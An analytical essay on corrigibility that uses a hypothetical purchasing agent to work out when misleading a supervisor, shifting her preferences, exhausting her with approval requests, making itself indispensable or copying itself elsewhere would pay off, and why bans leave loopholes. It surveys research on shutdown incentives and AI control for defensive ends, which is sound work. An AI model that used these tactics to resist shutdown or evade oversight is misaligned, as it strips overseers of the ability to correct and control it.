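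A record from before the change would help. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that overseers write down their own view before they see an agent's recommendation, so that the recommendation doesn't anchor them. If the supervisor had written down in January how much surplus stock would justify a halt, she or a colleague could compare that with how much she tolerates in June.

The comparison would show that her preferences had changed, but not whether the agent had done anything wrong, since it might have given her a good argument for caring less about surplus stock. Even careful definitions of a controllable system can allow this kind of influence. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define an agent that obeys requests to shut down, ensures that the human asks whenever shutting down would be better, and can always be shut down without harm. They show that such an agent benefits the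 human overall, but it could still influence the human's mood, preferences, or instructions about other things, provided it did enough good to compensate. In their example, an AI cures cancer but also manipulates someone into giving it more computing power.

### When the person's preferences define success

The supervisor's preferences matter to the purchasing agent only because they affect whether she halts it. For many AI systems, people's preferences matter more directly because they define what counts as success. A recommender system may earn a reward each time a user clicks, and developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers. Such a system can raise its score by satisfying those preferences better or by changing them so they are easier to satisfy, like the AI in Yudkowsky's example that gains from easier requests.

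*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models an AI that can change its reward function by influencing a person. In the standard model of reinforcement learning, an agent's actions move it from state to state, and one fixed function sets the reward at each step. In the paper's model, the function depends on the person's "cognitive state", which includes beliefs and emotions as well as preferences, and the AI's actions can change that state.

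In Carroll and colleagues' main example, an AI system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. Bob dislikes them at first and rates the experience at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he then rates the same material at +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, its total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. A system that plans three or more steps ahead will therefore convert him, although the original Bob would not want to see such material even if he later became a believer. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning implicitly have this objective, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment.

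The obvious fix of judging everything by the person's initial preferences can lock people in. If Bob were already a conspiracy theorist when the system learned his preferences, it would keep him one and pull him back if he began to lose interest. Asking him about his preferences again every year might not help, since he would probably give the same answer.

An AI that serves someone's initial preferences can also end up changing them. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate being one. A system that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though, once he is a poet, he rates every step at −10.

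Judging everything by the person's final preferences is worse, because the system would then convert Bob even if it planned only one step ahead. Only the ratings Bob gives after his conversion would count. Carroll and colleagues think that the usual way of training language models on human feedback resembles this objective, because people rate answers after reading them. A model can therefore score well by flattering its raters, sounding authoritative or hiding information.

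Planning further ahead can also make a system either more or less likely to influence people in these ways. A system that plans only a short way ahead cannot carry out slow schemes and has less time to benefit from any change it makes in people. But some influence helps the system's goal immediately and hurts it more later. For example, clickbait gets a click today but makes users distrust the site, so a recommender that plans only a short way ahead chooses it, while one that plans further ahead may not.

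Carroll and colleagues also considered a simple class of cases in which a person has two possible cognitive states and cannot return from the second to the first. They proved that a system that plans far enough ahead will always move the person to the second state if it can earn a higher long-run average reward from the person in that state than in the first.

They compared eight objectives and found that each could either reward unwanted influence or make the system too cautious to be useful. The strictest allows a course of action only if the person, in every cognitive state they might reach, would like it at least as much as having the system do nothing. In Bob's case, only doing nothing meets this condition. They also found that good influence can't be told from bad by the numbers alone, because changing Bob can seem to benefit him if the same numbers describe a different situation.

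These are small constructed cases, and Carroll and colleagues assumed that the system's designers know the person's preferences and how they would change. The cases show that each objective can fail, but not how often deployed systems fail this way. The lesson also applies to overseers. If the company scored the purchasing agent on its supervisor's satisfaction instead of its orders, the agent could raise its score by lowering her standards, even if she never thought of halting it.

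### Weakened resolve

A supervisor may know that the agent is wasting money, think that she ought to halt it, and still not do so. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* gives Michael Bratman's example of Sam, who is depressed and deep into a bottle of wine although he has to get up early. Sam agrees that it would be best to stop, but keeps drinking. Michael Stocker explains such cases by arguing that mood, energy and interest affect whether people are moved to do what they think best.

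Philosophers disagree about how to describe Sam's failure. Cohen and Handfield, in *Rational Capacities, Resolve, and Weakness of Will*, treat resolve as a separate rational capacity for keeping to one's intentions. Richard Holton's similar view, discussed in *Weakness of will as intention-violation* (2007), is that the central cases of weak will are failures to act on an intention, rather than actions against one's better judgement. Donald Davidson held that nobody freely acts against a final judgement. On his account, Sam has concluded only that the reasons he has considered favour stopping. If Davidson is right, a worn-down supervisor fails to reach a final judgement instead of failing to act on one. The agent benefits either way, because the supervisor halts it in 30 quarters instead of 50.

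The easiest way for an agent to wear down its overseer is to ask for her approval two hundred times a day, and it needs to know almost nothing about her to do this. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI search company Perplexity have identified "approval fatigue" as a core vulnerability, meaning that people who get used to confirmation prompts start approving actions without scrutiny. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with AI agents and files, and links 105 of them to the way users reviewed the agents' actions. In 80 cases, users had let the agent act without asking, since the alternative was to answer hundreds of prompts per session.

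An agent can have these effects without aiming to tire anyone. Mitchell and colleagues argue that overseeing an AI agent wears down the abilities the job requires. They also describe a possible feedback loop in which a tired overseer approves quickly, developers count the approvals as successes, and further training favours confident, easily skimmed summaries that discourage scrutiny. Training would then weaken overseers without anyone intending it. A tired overseer also misses evidence, so fatigue can reduce halts by more than the table shows.

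Rest cures fatigue, but Mitchell and colleagues also review evidence that long use of automation erodes people's skills, which may take longer to recover. They suggest watching for an overseer who reviews work faster but approves the same share of it, overrules the agent less often, or stops asking for more information when the stakes rise. Fewer objections could also mean that the agent has improved. To tell the difference, an organisation can plant known errors in the agent's work and see whether she catches them. Mitchell and colleagues concede that such monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that people may start aiming for good scores instead of careful oversight.

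Delay helps the agent even if the halt eventually comes, and the supervisor may notice only that there is always a sensible reason to wait. If the agent's 100 orders are spread evenly over the quarter, a halt two-fifths of the way through leaves it with 40. Suppose it persuades her to wait for one more review, and the halt comes seven-tenths of the way through instead. If the chance of a halt is still 50%, the agent can now expect half of 100 plus half of 70, or 85 orders, which is 15 more than before.

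Threats take much more knowledge. The agent must know something that a supervisor wants to keep secret, or control something that she is afraid to lose, and she must believe that it would carry out the threat. Carey and Everitt count threats, along with deception and withheld information, as the main kinds of manipulation to fear from a powerful agent trying to avoid shutdown. But a supervisor who receives a threat knows that something is wrong, unlike one who has been flattered for six months, and she may tell a colleague who has nothing to fear.

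The agent can also make halting it harmful. If it becomes the only one that knows the suppliers' terms and passwords, stopping it will disrupt the company for weeks. Carey and Everitt observe that an agent could avoid shutdown in this way while obeying every instruction and keeping its overseer alert, because she would be right not to ask for a halt that did serious harm. The agent has then changed her situation and left her resolve intact. Embarrassment, by contrast, could weaken her resolve. If the agent encourages her to praise it to the board, halting it a month later may still be best for the company, but she would have to admit her mistake to the board.

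*Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) includes a rubric for spotting an AI system that resists shutdown by raising practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of a transition, the money already spent, lost institutional memory and users' dependence on the system. Any of these objections may be true, and a good adviser would mention a real risk. The rubric's test is whether the system weighs the decision on its merits and offers to help with the transition. This test is reasonable but hard to apply to a single answer.

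### Tracing the incentive in a diagram

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, give a general test for whether a goal supplies a reason to control some fact. They use a causal influence diagram, which shows an agent's decision, the facts around it and the payoff that the agent is trying to maximise. An arrow from one item to another means that the first directly affects the second. If the purchasing agent's decision is how to deal with its supervisor and number its orders, the diagram contains these routes:

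- decision → her belief → her judgement → halt → orders placed
- decision → her preferences → her judgement → halt → orders placed
- decision → her resolve → halt → orders placed
- decision → whether an order number is odd or even

The last route stops there, because nothing that affects the number of orders depends on whether an order number is odd or even.

Everitt and colleagues define an "instrumental control incentive" by supposing that one fact took the value it would have had under a different decision, while everything else stayed the same. An agent has an incentive to control that fact if, under every policy that is best for its goal, some such change would alter its expected payoff. In their notation, the condition is E[U_X(d)] ≠ E[U], where U is the payoff and X(d) is the value the fact X would take under the alternative decision d.

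Suppose the purchasing agent can send either an honest report or a misleading one. The misleading report serves its goal best, with 94 expected orders. If the agent sent that report but the supervisor had the belief an honest report would have given her, and everything else stayed the same, the agent would expect 70 orders. Because her belief affects the expected number of orders, the agent has an incentive to control it. Changing an order's ID number from 4416 to 4417 would leave the expected number of orders at 94, so the agent has no incentive to control whether the ID number is odd or even.

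Everitt and colleagues proved that a diagram allows a control incentive on a fact if and only if a path of arrows runs from the decision through that fact to the payoff. The lack of such a path therefore rules out the incentive, whatever the numbers are. When a path exists, some set of numbers would produce an incentive, but the actual numbers might not. A supervisor who halted the agent every March regardless of its reports would give it no reason to mislead her about February.

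An agent has a control incentive over something only if its decisions can affect that thing and that thing affects its payoff. The supervisor's preferences before the agent arrived affect how often she halts it, so the agent would benefit if they had been different, but it can't change them. Everitt and colleagues say that such a fact has "value of control" without a control incentive. The agent has no control incentive over order numbers either, because it controls them completely but they do not affect its payoff.

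Their example is a recommender system that chooses posts to maximise clicks. The posts affect the user's opinions, which affect the clicks, so the system has an incentive to control the user's opinions. If its payoff is instead the number of clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's original tastes, changing the user's opinions no longer increases its payoff. They add that Stuart Russell's worry about an advanced AI manipulating its overseer to obtain reward can be understood as an incentive to control the overseer's behaviour.

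Carey and Everitt use a similar diagram, with the human's request to shut down placed between two decisions by the agent. Their example is a chatbot trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. It can change the user by steering the conversation so that they never ask to stop, or it can open a new chat window after they ask, which doesn't depend on changing them.

A path does not show why an agent did something. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes control incentives from intentions. Control incentives concern whether the best policies for a goal would gain or lose from control over a fact, while intentions concern an agent's reasons for choosing its policy. An outcome can be intentional only if it helps the agent obtain its payoff, so intention also requires a path. But a path can exist without intention. If the company itself required the purchasing agent to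 seek approval for every order, the requests could tire the supervisor and benefit the agent, even though it did not send them for that reason.

The diagram also doesn't show how large each effect is. The routes through belief, preferences and resolve look equally important, though in the example they are worth 24, 18 and 12 orders. Whoever draws the diagram has to know which arrows to include. A designer who thought of the agent's messages only as information might leave out the arrow from approval requests to the supervisor's resolve, and so conclude that the agent would gain nothing by sending two hundred requests a day.

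## Telling a rule the goal pushes against from one it is indifferent to

A company with dozens of rules for its purchasing agent needs to know which ones the agent's goal pushes against, and how strongly. To find the instrumental pressure on a rule, the company works out how much breaking the rule would advance the goal, ignoring any penalty.

### A gain that survives the penalty

LessWrong's *Instrumental pressure*, a wiki entry on an online forum about reasoning and AI, explains why the penalty is left out of the sum. Its example is an AI that values only paperclips, at one unit of utility each, and could turn a human body into 1,000 of them. If the AI also has a penalty of 1,000,000 units for killing a human, killing someone has a net utility of −999,000, so the AI won't do it. If human bodies were useless for making paperclips, the net utility would be −1,000,000. The AI refrains in both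 cases, but in the first it still has 1,000 units' worth of paperclips to gain from killing.

The difference shows when the AI's options change. Suppose it finds a way to turn people into paperclips that yields 900 paperclips per person and doesn't count as killing them. The penalty wouldn't apply, so the AI would gain the full 900 units. An AI with no use for human bodies would gain nothing from this method and have no reason to look for it.

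The purchasing agent expects 70 orders if it reports honestly and 94 if it misleads its supervisor, so the pressure on the honesty rule is 24 orders. If the company deducted 50 orders from the agent's score for a misleading report, that score would fall to 44 and the agent would do better to be honest, but the pressure would still be 24 orders.

The measure fits an agent that rates its options by their consequences, which some systems may not do in all their reasoning. A LessWrong entry describes an AI in which a fixed rule decides which questions it thinks about and excludes looking for ways round a penalty. The AI assigns no expected utility to options it never rates, so the idea of pressure may not apply to them. The entry also warns that something like this pressure can arise in systems that do not seem to weigh consequences.

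### Three rules for one agent

Suppose the company tells the agent to give purchase orders even numbers, not to email suppliers after 6 pm, and not to mislead its supervisor.

An odd order number neither helps nor hinders the agent's goal, so the goal is indifferent to the numbering rule. The agent will still break the rule sometimes. It might copy a supplier's reference number into the wrong field, or count from the wrong starting point after a software update. But these are accidents, and the agent doesn't look for chances to use an odd number. A more careful agent will have fewer accidents, and a form that rejects odd numbers would probably end the problem, because the agent gains nothing by getting around the form.

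The email rule hinders the agent a little. If a few suppliers make discount offers in the first week of each quarter that lapse overnight, the agent could place two more orders by replying the same evening. The gain is two orders whether or not the supervisor halts the agent later in the quarter, and it would not grow if a halt became more damaging.

Misleading the supervisor gains 24 orders because it cuts the chance of a halt from 50% to 10%, and each halt costs 60 orders. The gain therefore depends on what the agent would lose:

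| Orders placed if the supervisor halts the agent | Gain from an odd number | Gain from evening emails | Gain from misleading her |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0 | 2 | 8 |
| 40 | 0 | 2 | 24 |
| 0 | 0 | 2 | 40 |

The gain also grows when the company trusts the agent with more. If the agent ran for a year, it could place 400 orders, or 40 if it were halted at its one review. Misleading the supervisor would then gain it 0.4 × 360 = 144 orders, while evening emails would gain it at most eight.

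Accidents and pressure from the goal also produce different patterns of error. An agent that misreads stock records will sometimes overstate the waste in the storeroom and sometimes understate it. Pressure favours only understatement, because overstating the waste makes a halt more likely. If nearly all the mistakes in an agent's reports reassure the supervisor, carelessness is unlikely to be the cause.

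A rule that protects overseers can still be under little pressure at times. If halts are so rare that the agent loses less than one order a quarter to them, it gains less from misleading its supervisor than from sending evening emails. Pressure on the email rule depends on when suppliers trade, but the agent has more reason to break the honesty rule the more a halt could take away.

The wording of a rule doesn't show how much pressure it is under. Suppose the accounts department starts checking a sample of purchases each week, and its software draws the sample only from even-numbered orders. The supervisor reads the results before deciding whether to halt the agent. An odd number now hides an order from the check, so the numbering rule is under the same kind of pressure as the honesty rule, even though its wording hasn't changed.

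### What a halt would have to be worth

Misleading someone usually takes effort. Soares and colleagues allowed for this in their shutdown button theorem, which gives the exact point at which the effort stops being worthwhile.

Suppose preparing a false report takes the agent as long as placing five orders, so that it ends the quarter with 95 orders instead of 100 if the supervisor lets it run. The false report still raises its chance of being left running from 0.5 to 0.9. Let *c* be the value of a halt to the agent, measured in orders. As in the theorem, *c* is the same whether or not the agent has misled the supervisor.

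- Honest report: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × *c*
- Misleading report: 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × *c*

The misleading report is better when 85.5 + 0.1*c* is more than 50 + 0.5*c*, which is when *c* is below 88.75. The theorem gives the same figure, 95 − (0.5 × 5) / 0.4 = 88.75, where 95 is the number of orders with the deception, 5 is the number lost to it, 0.5 is the chance of running on anyway, and 0.4 is the increase in that chance.

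In the example, a halt is worth only 40 orders, so the agent expects 89.5 orders if it misleads her and 70 if it doesn't, even though misleading her loses it five orders. The agent would still do better to mislead her if that lost it 26 orders, but not if it lost 27 or more.

The theorem also has a reverse case, in which a halt is worth so much that the agent gains by causing one. Suppose the agent could spend five orders' worth of time making itself look worse than it is, to raise the chance of a halt from 0.5 to 0.9. It would gain by doing this if a halt were worth more than 101.25 orders. If a company credited its agent with 120 orders for each halt, to make it relaxed about being halted, the agent would have a reason to frighten its supervisor. Its goal would again push against the honesty rule, but in the opposite direction.

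Soares and colleagues avoided defining manipulation as giving something up to make a shutdown less likely. An agent might put extra work into making sure that a program it builds will also accept correction, and this might reassure the programmers. The agent would then have given something up and made a shutdown less likely without manipulating anybody.

The purchasing agent has an option of this kind. Instead of writing a false report, it could spend the same time returning surplus goods to suppliers. If the supervisor then saw a tidier storeroom and halted the agent in only 10 quarters out of 100, the agent would expect 89.5 orders, the same as if it had misled her. Clark calls the honest route trust and the dishonest one capture. To tell them apart, Clark proposes imagining that the supervisor's view of the agent's conduct stays accurate whatever the agent does. If the agent would still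 gain as much, it is relying on trust. The agent would lose the gain from a false report but keep the gain from returning the goods.

### Why an agent may not act on the pressure

The case of the returned goods shows one reason why pressure need not lead to action. The agent has another option that serves its goal equally well, so it gains nothing extra by lying. Overseers can encourage this by making it easy to earn their confidence honestly, for example by recording returned stock promptly so that the supervisor sees it before her review.

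In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley considers two other reasons an agent might leave its shutdown button alone and asks whether developers could rely on either.

Interference uses up resources, so an agent may be better off getting on with its work. Whether it is depends on how far ahead it looks. Suppose a purchasing agent that isn't halted this quarter will run for another and place 100 more orders, while a halted one stays off for good. An agent that counts only the present quarter would give up as many as 26 orders to mislead its supervisor. An agent that counts both quarters expects 0.5 × 200 + 0.5 × 40 = 120 orders if it is honest, and would give up as many as 71 to mislead. This matches Thornley's result that more patient agents give up more to interfere. He argues that developers can't avoid the problem by building impatient agents, because an agent needs some patience to be useful,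 and more patience generally makes it more useful.

The agent may also dislike interfering with oversight, apart from any effect on its orders. Suppose training has made the purchasing agent averse to misleading people, so that it would give up as many as 30 orders to avoid doing so. In an ordinary quarter, misleading its supervisor would gain it only 24 orders, so it reports honestly. If the company then gives it the year-long job, where misleading the supervisor would gain it 144 orders, the same aversion is no longer enough. A test in the ordinary quarter would have shown honest reports and given no warning that the agent would mislead its supervisor in the longer job.

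Thornley doubts that developers could be confident that such an aversion was general and strong enough for all likely circumstances, since they cannot yet predict or explain much of what AI systems do. Thorstad's point about agents with several goals still holds, so the gain alone doesn't show that an AI will misbehave. But a company that has never tested the aversion against a larger gain shouldn't conclude from it that the AI is safe.

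### What each response to oversight costs

*The Veto Variable* describes four ways an agent with a settled goal could respond to people who might stop it, and compares the drawbacks of each.

An agent that complies keeps working and accepts that it may be halted. Complying takes no effort and provokes nobody, but it does not reduce the expected loss from intervention, which is 30 orders for the purchasing agent.

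Indispensability means becoming so useful that overseers are reluctant to intervene. The agent has to use some of its capacity to help them, and that effort is wasted if they find a substitute.

Influence means making overseers less likely to want a halt, through negotiation or gradual persuasion. It takes time and exposes the agent to detection. Clark thinks that attempts at influence and indispensability most often fail without anyone noticing.

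Removal means taking away the overseers' power to intervene. The agent loses whatever they were supplying, such as electricity, hardware, maintenance and money, and a failed attempt is very likely to bring about the intervention it was trying to avoid.

The comparison uses one formula for the net gain of a response over compliance:

R = *q*Δ − *c* − *p*(*d′* − *d*)

Here *q* is the chance that the response works, and Δ is the expected loss it prevents if it does. *c* now stands for the loss the agent takes from making the attempt, whatever happens. The attempt provokes an intervention with probability *p*, and *d′* is the loss from that intervention. *d* is the expected loss the agent already faced.

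Suppose the purchasing agent tries to influence its supervisor over several weeks and gives up five orders to do so. The attempt has a 60% chance of saving 24 orders, a 20% chance of being found out, and a 20% chance of having no effect. If the supervisor finds out, she is certain to halt the agent, so it loses 60 orders instead of the 30 it expected to lose. The expected net gain is 0.6 × 24 − 5 − 0.2 × 30 = 3.4 orders, so the attempt is just worthwhile.

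The company can change that result in two ways. If better records raised the chance of discovery to 35%, the net gain would be 14.4 − 5 − 10.5 = −1.1, and the agent would do better to comply. If the chance stayed at 20% but the supervisor would respond to a discovery by cancelling all the agent's orders for the quarter, the agent would lose 100 orders if discovered, and the net gain would be 14.4 − 5 − 14 = −4.6. The pressure on the honesty rule is the same in all three cases.

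Removing human control usually leaves an agent worse off if it depends on people. Suppose the purchasing agent could escape the company's control, but would lose the company's bank account and with it 80 of its 100 orders. It would save the 30 orders it expected to lose through halts, so it would end up 50 orders worse off even if the attempt were certain to succeed and required no resources. Clark notes that this deterrent weakens as agents become more capable and need people less. It is also much weaker when the agent locks out only the few people who can halt it, because everyone else would keep supplying what it needs.

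He also describes a route he calls bypass, in which an agent might copy itself to computers its overseers don't control, so that their power to halt it no longer matters. The threat of a severe response does little to deter this, because the overseers can't carry it out against an agent that has left. They would have to detect the copying, or rely on the disadvantages to the agent of running on its own.

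Clark checks his comparison against employees, firms and state contractors, who also answer to someone who can end the arrangement. They almost never try to remove that person, but firms do make themselves too big to fail, lobby their regulators and withhold information from their supervisors. If agents face similar incentives, a company should worry less about open revolt than about a supervisor who slowly loses the means or the will to object.

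A goal that values human welfare gives an AI a reason not to manipulate its overseers, though perhaps a weak one. Clark considers an AI that aims at the total welfare of humanity, and supposes that manipulating an overseer destroys at most all of that overseer's own welfare. He assumes that about 20,000 people work at the leading laboratories and their regulators, out of a world population of 8.1 billion. Manipulating all of them would then reduce total welfare by at most about 2.5 millionths, so the AI would be deterred only from manipulation that gained it less than that. The 20,000 is a rough figure, and the calculation also depends on the AI's possible achievement being equal in size to the welfare of everyone alive. The loss would be much larger if the AI had to manipulate the public as well, or if its goal counted unaccountable power as a harm to everyone subject to it.

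The formula covers one decision at a time, so it would miss a plan in which an agent first weakens its overseers' vigilance and then tries something that would have been too risky before. No one has measured the quantities in the formula for a real system, and Clark draws no conclusion about which response an agent would choose. The formula is still useful to a company because it separates what the company can change, such as the chance of detection, from the gain that would remain if detection failed.

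### Questions to ask about a rule

For an agent whose goal an intervention would set back, three questions separate rules under this pressure from other rules.

1. If the agent broke the rule, would its overseers become less likely to step in, or step in later?
2. Would the gain from a breach grow if the agent had more to lose from being stopped?
3. Would a breach bring the same kind of gain on the agent's next task, even if that task were quite different?

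The last question matters because a company often moves an agent from job to job. When an agent moves from buying supplies to translating novels, a spending limit hardly affects its work, but a supervisor might still stop it.

| Rule | Overseers less likely to step in? | Gain grows with what a halt would cost? | Same gain on other tasks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give orders even numbers | No | No | No |
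| Don't email suppliers after 6 pm | No | No | Only where people trade in the evening |
| Stay within the spending limit | No, and more likely if they notice | No | Only where money is the constraint |
| Keep a complete log of actions | Yes, if they rely on the log | Yes | Yes |
| Send at most ten approval requests a day | Yes, because more would tire them | Yes | Yes |
| Don't mislead the supervisor | Yes | Yes | Yes |

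A company that wants to know whether its agent will act on the pressure to break a rule also has to ask what the agent would lose by breaking it, who would notice, what they would do about it, and whether an honest alternative would serve the goal as well. The answers can change within a week, for example when the one colleague who reads the logs goes on holiday.

The rules on logs and approval requests are the easiest to misjudge. An agent can keep its supervisor from learning of a purchase by leaving it out of the log, without writing anything false. But because these rules look like office procedure, a company might well group them with the rule on order numbers and check them just as rarely.

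## Why a ban or a penalty leaves the pressure in place

A company that finds its agent gains from misleading the supervisor can forbid this and lower the agent's score each time it misleads her. A large enough penalty changes what the agent chooses, but the agent could still gain up to 24 orders from any way of misleading her that the penalty misses.

### The argument of 2015

In the paper that introduced corrigibility, Soares and colleagues considered adding separate penalties to an agent's utility function for deceiving or manipulating its programmers, blocking access to its shutdown button, and building new agents without a shutdown button. They thought the approach generally unsatisfactory.

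Soares and colleagues describe an agent that does better by its current goal if its programmers believe they meant to give it that goal, because they would otherwise rewrite the agent. A penalty for deception doesn't remove this benefit. It makes actions that fit the definition of deception less attractive, but other actions keep their value, so the agent's best plan may be one that creates the false belief in a way the definition doesn't cover. The penalty therefore gives the agent a reason to search for what Soares and colleagues call "exotic ways of affecting the programmer's beliefs".

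The paper also objects to the search itself, even if it finds nothing, because the designers would have written a program that looks for ways to harm them and would be relying on it to fail. The paper compares this to a toaster that burns bread, which an engineer shouldn't fix by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Even if a failed search for a way around a restriction does no damage, developers can't safely assume that the search will fail. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* explains that it may be more inventive than the people trying to anticipate it. Suppose developers keep an AI's computers disconnected from the internet and have checked every cable. The AI might still vary its memory accesses so that the hardware gives off mobile-phone signals, or it might persuade an operator to connect it. Arbital adds that people have already thought of these two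 routes, so they are not the ones to worry about most.

Arbital still recommends disconnecting the computers. A nuclear power station has a concrete shell in case the core melts, but its operators still try to prevent a meltdown. Similarly, a penalty for misleading the supervisor is worth having as a fallback, but the company shouldn't rely on it to make the agent honest.

### When a ban leads to a near copy

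After a ban, an AI's search turns to another action, which alignment researchers call the nearest unblocked strategy. Their standard example is an AI that aims to make people happy and plans to give them heroin. If its designers penalise heroin, it looks for another drug with almost the same effect, and if they penalise that one, it looks for a third.

The agent must search for actions by their consequences, or by some other standard that similar actions also meet. A false report serves the purchasing agent's goal because it makes a halt less likely, and many other actions would do the same.

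The domain must be rich, meaning that it contains more possible actions than the designers can list. Noughts and crosses has only nine squares, so a designer who bans the centre can check whether any other square would serve the same purpose. Real settings rarely allow such a complete check. Soares and colleagues cite an experiment by Bird and Layzell, who used a genetic algorithm, which improves designs by varying and selecting them, to develop an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. One resulting design used the tracks on a circuit board as a radio and picked up signals from nearby computers. A designer listing bad oscillators to exclude would be unlikely to think of a radio.

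The designers' definition of what is bad must also be incomplete. Chess is complex, but checkmate has an exact definition, so a chess program's engineers never have to patch its definition of a win. "Misleading" has no exact definition. Like "poisonous," it is one word for many different things, and a list of all poisonous molecules by structure would be very long and irregular. A short rule against misleading people works between colleagues because they use experience to fill in what it leaves out.

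The rule about order numbers meets none of the three conditions. The agent gains nothing from an odd number, every whole number is either odd or even, and the definition of "even" has no gaps.

### What the purchasing agent does next

Suppose the company defines misleading as making a false statement and deducts 30 orders for it. The agent now expects 64 orders if it makes a false report, fewer than the 70 it expects from honesty. But it could still mislead the supervisor with a report in which every sentence is true, by describing the quarter's urgent purchases and leaving out the rest. If the supervisor then halts the agent in 12 quarters out of 100 instead of 10, the agent expects 92.8 orders, 1.2 fewer than before the penalty.

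The company then widens the definition to cover any report that gives the supervisor a false belief. The agent now does best by changing her preferences, so that she knows about the waste but minds it less. When the company penalises that as well, the agent can wear her down with approval requests.

| What the company penalises | What serves the goal best | Expected orders |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | A false report | 94 |
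| False statements | A true but selective report | 92.8 |
| Any misleading report | Changing her preferences | 88 |
| Misleading reports and changing her preferences | Weakening her resolve with approval requests | 82 |
| All of these | Honest reports, unless the agent finds another way | 70 |

The agent has at least one other option, which is to persuade the supervisor to wait for one more review before halting it. This leaves it with 85 orders even if she halts it as often as before. An extra review can be sensible, so a ban on wearing people down might not cover it. The agent would have used this method first if it had thought of it, because sending approval requests left it with 82 orders. The company therefore can't assume that the methods left after a ban are worth less to the agent than the one it banned.

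### Penalties that don't always apply

The table assumes that the company penalizes every breach, but someone has to notice a breach first, and a successful deception is one that the supervisor doesn't notice. If the company applies the 30-order penalty with probability r, a misleading report leaves the agent with 94 − 30r orders on average, which is more than 70 whenever r is below 0.8. Even an agent that the company caught three times out of four would expect 71.5 orders, so it would gain slightly by misleading the supervisor.

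A heavier penalty can make up for weak detection. If the company caught only one misleading report in ten, a penalty of more than 240 orders would remove the agent's expected gain. Weak detection is a harder problem in training. A training process can penalise only the deception it detects, so a system can avoid penalties equally well by becoming honest or by becoming harder to catch.

A very heavy penalty can help with gaps in the definition, as long as the agent is unsure where they are. Suppose the deduction is 1,000 orders, and the agent thinks there is a 2% chance that the company would count an attempt to change the supervisor's preferences as misleading. The expected deduction is 20 orders, which is more than the 18 it would gain, so it leaves her preferences alone. But if the company wrongly judged 3% of honest reports to be misleading, the agent would lose an average of 30 orders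 per honest report, which would give it a reason to report as little as possible. The agent's uncertainty would also shrink as it saw how the company judged particular cases.

### How often a search pays

Suppose that looking for a new way round the bans takes as much time as placing half an order, and that a successful search would gain the agent 18 orders. The search is worthwhile for the agent if the chance of success is above 0.5 ÷ 18, or about 2.8%.

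Although 95% of attempts fail, the agent has reason to try again after each failure, because an attempt gains it 0.9 orders on average and takes half an order's worth of time. If the attempts are independent, the chance that 50 in a row all fail is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%, so the agent has about a 92% chance of finding a way round within 50 attempts. If it stopped at its first success, or after 50 failures, it would spend about nine orders' worth of time on average.

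The same calculation gives different results for the company's other rules. Getting round the ban on evening emails would gain the agent only two orders, so searching for a way to do it is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 25%. Searching for a way round the even-number rule is never worthwhile, because the agent would lose half an order even if it were certain to succeed.

These results assume that the attempts are independent. If the 5% is instead the chance that the company has left any gap, and one search would find it, then 50 searches have the same 5% chance of success as one. Real attempts probably fall somewhere between these cases, because similar attempts tend to fail for the same reason. If a company ran 50 copies of the agent and each made one independent attempt, the chance that at least one succeeded would also be 92%.

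Whether the agent keeps looking also depends on how much it could still gain. If the company's bans left only methods worth less than ten orders, an attempt with a 5% chance of success would gain the agent less than half an order on average, and it would stop looking. So bans can work without closing every gap, as long as the remaining gaps aren't worth finding. But a larger job can make the search worthwhile again. In the year-long job, misleading the supervisor would gain the agent 144 orders, so searching for a way to do it would be worthwhile if the chance of success were above about 0.35%.

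The company could also penalise the search itself. LessWrong describes an AI that is penalised for looking for ways round its penalties. The penalty might deter the AI from looking, but finding a way round would be just as valuable to it as before. The AI might then do something similar that doesn't count as searching, such as building a separate calculator to do the searching. The purchasing agent, for example, could buy software that rewrites its reports and keeps whichever wording is followed by the fewest halts.

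Changing the goal directly can move the pressure elsewhere in the same way. Arbital works through several attempts to repair an AI that has a shutdown button:

- If the designers add a clause that makes the AI want the button to exist, the AI wants the button to exist but stay unpressed.
- If they make it want the button pressed whenever its operators want to press it, the AI wants the operators not to want this.
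- If they make it want to shut down once someone has pressed the button, the AI wants to create another agent to finish the job in its place.

The designers might instead try to build an AI that never thinks about the button. Arbital doubts this would be easy, because a system that looks for the best explanation of what it observes will tend to represent whatever is there. The purchasing agent in the example has to forecast how many orders it will place, and its forecasts go wrong mainly because of the supervisor's halts.

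### Agents that keep rules without weighing them

All of this assumes an agent that chooses by comparing the consequences of its options. People don't always do that. Someone who keeps a promise because it is a promise usually isn't looking for the most they can gain without quite breaking it.

In *Ethical Injunctions* (2008), Yudkowsky described a rule that an AI might keep without weighing it. If the AI ever decides that deceiving its programmers is the right thing to do, it shuts itself down in a controlled way instead. His reason is that the decision is itself evidence of a fault. Suppose 5% of AIs under development have badly mistaken goals, and 80% of these eventually decide to deceive their programmers, while only 1% of the sound ones do. Among 10,000 AIs, 400 faulty ones and 95 sound ones would reach that decision, so an AI that reached it would have about an 81% chance of being faulty.

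The shutdown has to be automatic. If the AI decided for itself whether to shut down, it would base that decision on the goal that had gone wrong, and would probably carry on.

Yudkowsky thought such a rule could survive even in an AI that rewrites its own code, as long as the AI knew its goal was unfinished and cared about what its programmers had meant. He hadn't worked out the mathematics, and he warned that an ad hoc patch couldn't achieve the same result. By contrast, the purchasing agent can place just as many orders after learning that the company meant to give it a different goal, so it would gain by deleting the rule if it could edit its own code. The rule is therefore more stable in an agent that doubts its own goal, and such an agent also benefits from having overseers.

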